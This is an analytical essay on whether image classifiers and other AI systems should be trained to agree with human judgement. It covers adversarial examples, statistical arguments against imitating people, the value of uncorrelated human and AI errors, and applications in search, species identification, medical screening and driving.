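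In 2015, Google engineers generated pictures that a trained network would classify as dumbbells, and the pictures included muscular arms. The training photographs had presumably shown people lifting the weights. A more cautious classifier could treat its labels as evidence of the intended category, not as a definition. It could separate "metal bar with knobs" from "flexed arm" and flag pictures that contained only one of them. But the photographs alone would not establish whether an arm without a weight should count. The classifier would need an answer from a person, or prior information about how people divide the world into objects. Similarly, a program might detect an unusual pattern of tiny changes in the panda photograph but have no information that people would ignore them.

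The risk is greater if a program searches for unusual inputs, as in making adversarial examples. Adversarial training can bring classifiers closer to people even on such images. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist small changes, then searched for somewhat larger changes that would alter the classifiers' answers. These changes measured at most 30 on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The same changes also altered the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. This is encouraging, although Reznik's experiments found large disagreements between people and classifiers trained in a similar way. Human judgement is not a perfectly stable standard either, since a search can find small changes that sway people.

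The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argued in a December 2025 talk that strange behaviour on some inputs does not show that a system will fail on the inputs that matter, or that its failures will be catastrophic. The talk was mainly about the motivations of advanced AI, but Carlsmith used image classifiers as an analogy. Classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they generalise reasonably well to many unfamiliar pictures.

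An audience member objected that an intense search would find exactly the inputs on which a classifier fails. Carlsmith agreed that this was a concern, but added that ChatGPT draws an ordinary cat when asked for the most cat-like picture possible. That is weak reassurance, because drawing a cat is a different task from searching for the image that a classifier scores highest as a cat. The safety argument is therefore strongest where someone may search for a classifier's weaknesses or where a single error could do great harm.

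### The statistical case against copying people

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object to fitting AI systems to observed human behaviour before people start using them. Their argument is about AI in general, but much of it applies to image classifiers.

One argument against agreement with people as the goal draws on a selection effect from physics. We can only observe a universe that allows observers to exist, so our observations are not a random sample of all possible universes. Human judgements are selective too, because they come from creatures with particular senses and interests. If a model has to deal with things outside those interests, human judgements are a biased sample of what it needs to learn. If researchers instead restrict its task to human concerns, it can hardly generalise beyond them.

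Collecting more judgements reduces random sampling error, but not the bias from leaving out part of the population. A million extra labels for X-rays would not reveal a sign of disease that none of the labellers could see. People may also change their judgements in response to the system, so the standard shifts while researchers are measuring it. Once a model has learned these biases, they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned.

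Rodemann and colleagues propose three alternatives:

- Designers can state principles in advance and train the model to follow them. For example, most people agree that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but they often break this rule when they have many options. A model that copied their choices would copy their lapses.
- People can inspect a trained model with tools that help to explain its answers, and then correct what they object to. This keeps the corrections visible.
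- Designers can apply explicit rules to a trained model's output.

They illustrate the last option with two ways of choosing words from the same language model. One produced text statistically more similar to human writing. The other scored better on a fixed formula that combined coherence with variety, and human judges found its text more coherent by 66% to 34%. But the researchers used human preference as the test of success, so the result shows that imitating human writing can be a poor way to please human readers, a narrower point than the paper's main claim.

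The best reply is that a sample is biased only relative to what it is meant to represent. If the label "gun" is meant to follow English usage, English speakers are the right population to sample. Sophie Bridgers argues similarly in a forum comment that people can be wrong about what their values imply, but that something counts as a human value only if people hold it, so checking a system against human values will always need human input.

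This reply works where human judgement settles a convention, but not where it is only evidence of a fact, as with the X-rays. Even for conventions, researchers can ask too few people or the wrong ones. The proposed alternatives also involve some human selection, because a person has to choose the principles. Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a model to human behaviour can improve its performance with little effort when good prediction is the only aim.

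### When shared errors are a cost

Agreement can also be a drawback when a person and a classifier check each other's work. Suppose each sorts the same X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture", and each is right 90% of the time. They will both be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the images if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they make exactly the same errors.

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
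|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 900 |
| Only one right | 180 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 100 |

If their errors are independent, the two disagree about 180 images, and a specialist who settles all of these correctly raises the final accuracy to 99%. If they make exactly the same errors, they never disagree, so no images go to the specialist and accuracy stays at 90%. The benefit depends on how well disagreements are settled, since tossing a coin would get only half of the 180 right and leave accuracy at 90% in both cases.

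Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. If error consistency is kappa and both are 90% accurate, they are both wrong on

kappa × 10% + (1 − kappa) × 1%

of the images. A kappa of 0.4 gives 4.6%. At a fixed accuracy, a classifier that scores higher on this measure of human-likeness is therefore less useful as a second opinion.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* reports that, on CIFAR-10 photographs, a person was right 81.9% of the time and a network 85.0%, and at least one of them was right on 95.8% of the images. When the same network was paired with a second one that was 90.0% accurate, at least one was right on only 92.3%. The person was less accurate than the second network but more useful as a partner, because the two networks shared most of their errors. Using the person's answer whenever the first network had low confidence raised accuracy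 by 5.1 points, while using another network's answer raised it by at most 2.4 points.

Outside image classification, too, a model's errors can correlate more with another model's than with people's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models, and 0.41 between those of a model and people.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, modelled when a person and a classifier do better together than two people or two classifiers. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who does not know how accurate the AI is. If the AI's predictions have a known minimum relation to the truth, and the AI tends to err in the opposite direction to the person, a cautious rule for using its advice is guaranteed to help. If they tend to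 err in the same direction, the guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person. In real forecasting data, people and language models tended to err in the same direction. Telling the models to look for factors that others had missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

A classifier's second opinion is useful only if people listen to it, which may be a reason for it to agree with them to some extent. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, simulated people who classified everyday objects and dog breeds with a classifier's help. They followed their own judgement when they were confident. When unsure, they were more likely to take the classifier's advice if it usually agreed with them on the pictures they felt confident about.

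| Help from a classifier | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.1% |
| Trained to agree with people where they are confident | 60.7% |
| Trained to be right where people are unsure | 70.0% |
| System that switches between the two | 75.1% |

The classifier trained for agreement earned the simulated people's trust and then gave them poor advice about the difficult pictures. The researchers based these simulated people on real data about human accuracy and confidence, but they assumed the link between agreement and trust. The results therefore show what would happen if agreement affected people's trust in this way, but not whether it does.

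### Four uses compared

For photo search, human judgement should usually be the standard. Someone who searches an album for "gun" wants the pictures they would call guns, and they decide whether that includes toys. Rodemann and colleagues would warn against learning what users want only from their clicks, because people can click only on pictures the search has already found, and they may adapt their habits to its results. That is a good reason to collect judgements more carefully, but not to replace them with another standard.

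Species identification should follow the facts about the animal. Amin and colleagues note that people are much less accurate on dog breeds than on everyday objects. A classifier that copied people would copy this weakness, and similar animal species can be just as confusing. Anyone counting a rare species has to count the right animals. Someone who takes the argument from meaning broadly might object that ordinary speakers decide what "polecat" means, but that only makes it reasonable for them to decide which name appears on the screen.

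In medicine, tissue tests and the later course of a disease should override what a doctor sees in a scan. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 breast cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. Tissue analysis or at least a year of follow-up had established the correct diagnosis. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that the human readers missed. An AI that copied the human readers perfectly would have missed those larger cancers too. These cases were selected because of the disagreement, so they don't show whether the AI or the human readers were better overall.

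Later outcomes are an imperfect standard, and they do not settle every decision. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies of breast screening, found that measured error rates depended partly on how complete the information about patients' true condition was and on how suspicious a scan had to look before the AI flagged it. From the most to the least cautious setting, the proportion of false alarms fell from 71.8% to 10.8%, while the proportion of missed cancers rose from 0.02% to 0.12%. Choosing a setting means weighing the consequences of the two kinds of error.

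In medicine, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call it a "non-human" error to confuse a benign skin lesion with a malignant one. They concede that people make some of these errors too, so the better reason to target these errors is the harm they do. Ilievski and colleagues see a role for human concepts when an AI predicts one type of tumour and a doctor diagnoses another, because there must then be some way to compare the reasons for the two answers. That is a good case for explanations that doctors can understand, but the doctor's answer should not become the ground truth.

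Driving models should be judged by the consequences of their driving. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains why imitating human drivers is a poor substitute for driving safely. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, and an imitator would learn to do the same. Imitation training also gives little weight to rare dangers. Suppose one situation in 100,000 contains an obstacle that human drivers always avoid, and a model gives equal probability to avoiding it and hitting it. Its loss in that situation is ln 2, about 0.69, which adds only 0.000007 to its average loss. A tiny improvement in predicting where people drive within a wide lane could lower the average loss by more than that.

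Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose many separate requirements, each with its own test situations and its own maximum acceptable loss. They aim to minimise the probability of failing a requirement, so good results on ordinary roads cannot make up for hitting obstacles. People still have to choose the requirements.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates give human perception a larger role, attributing most fatal crashes in autonomous driving to errors that a person would not make, such as failing to recognise a white truck against a cloudy sky. This is a good argument for requiring a car to recognise whatever an attentive driver would, but not for excusing it when it misses a hazard that people would miss too. Pedestrians also have to anticipate what a car will do, which is a reason for it to move in ways they expect, however it recognises them.
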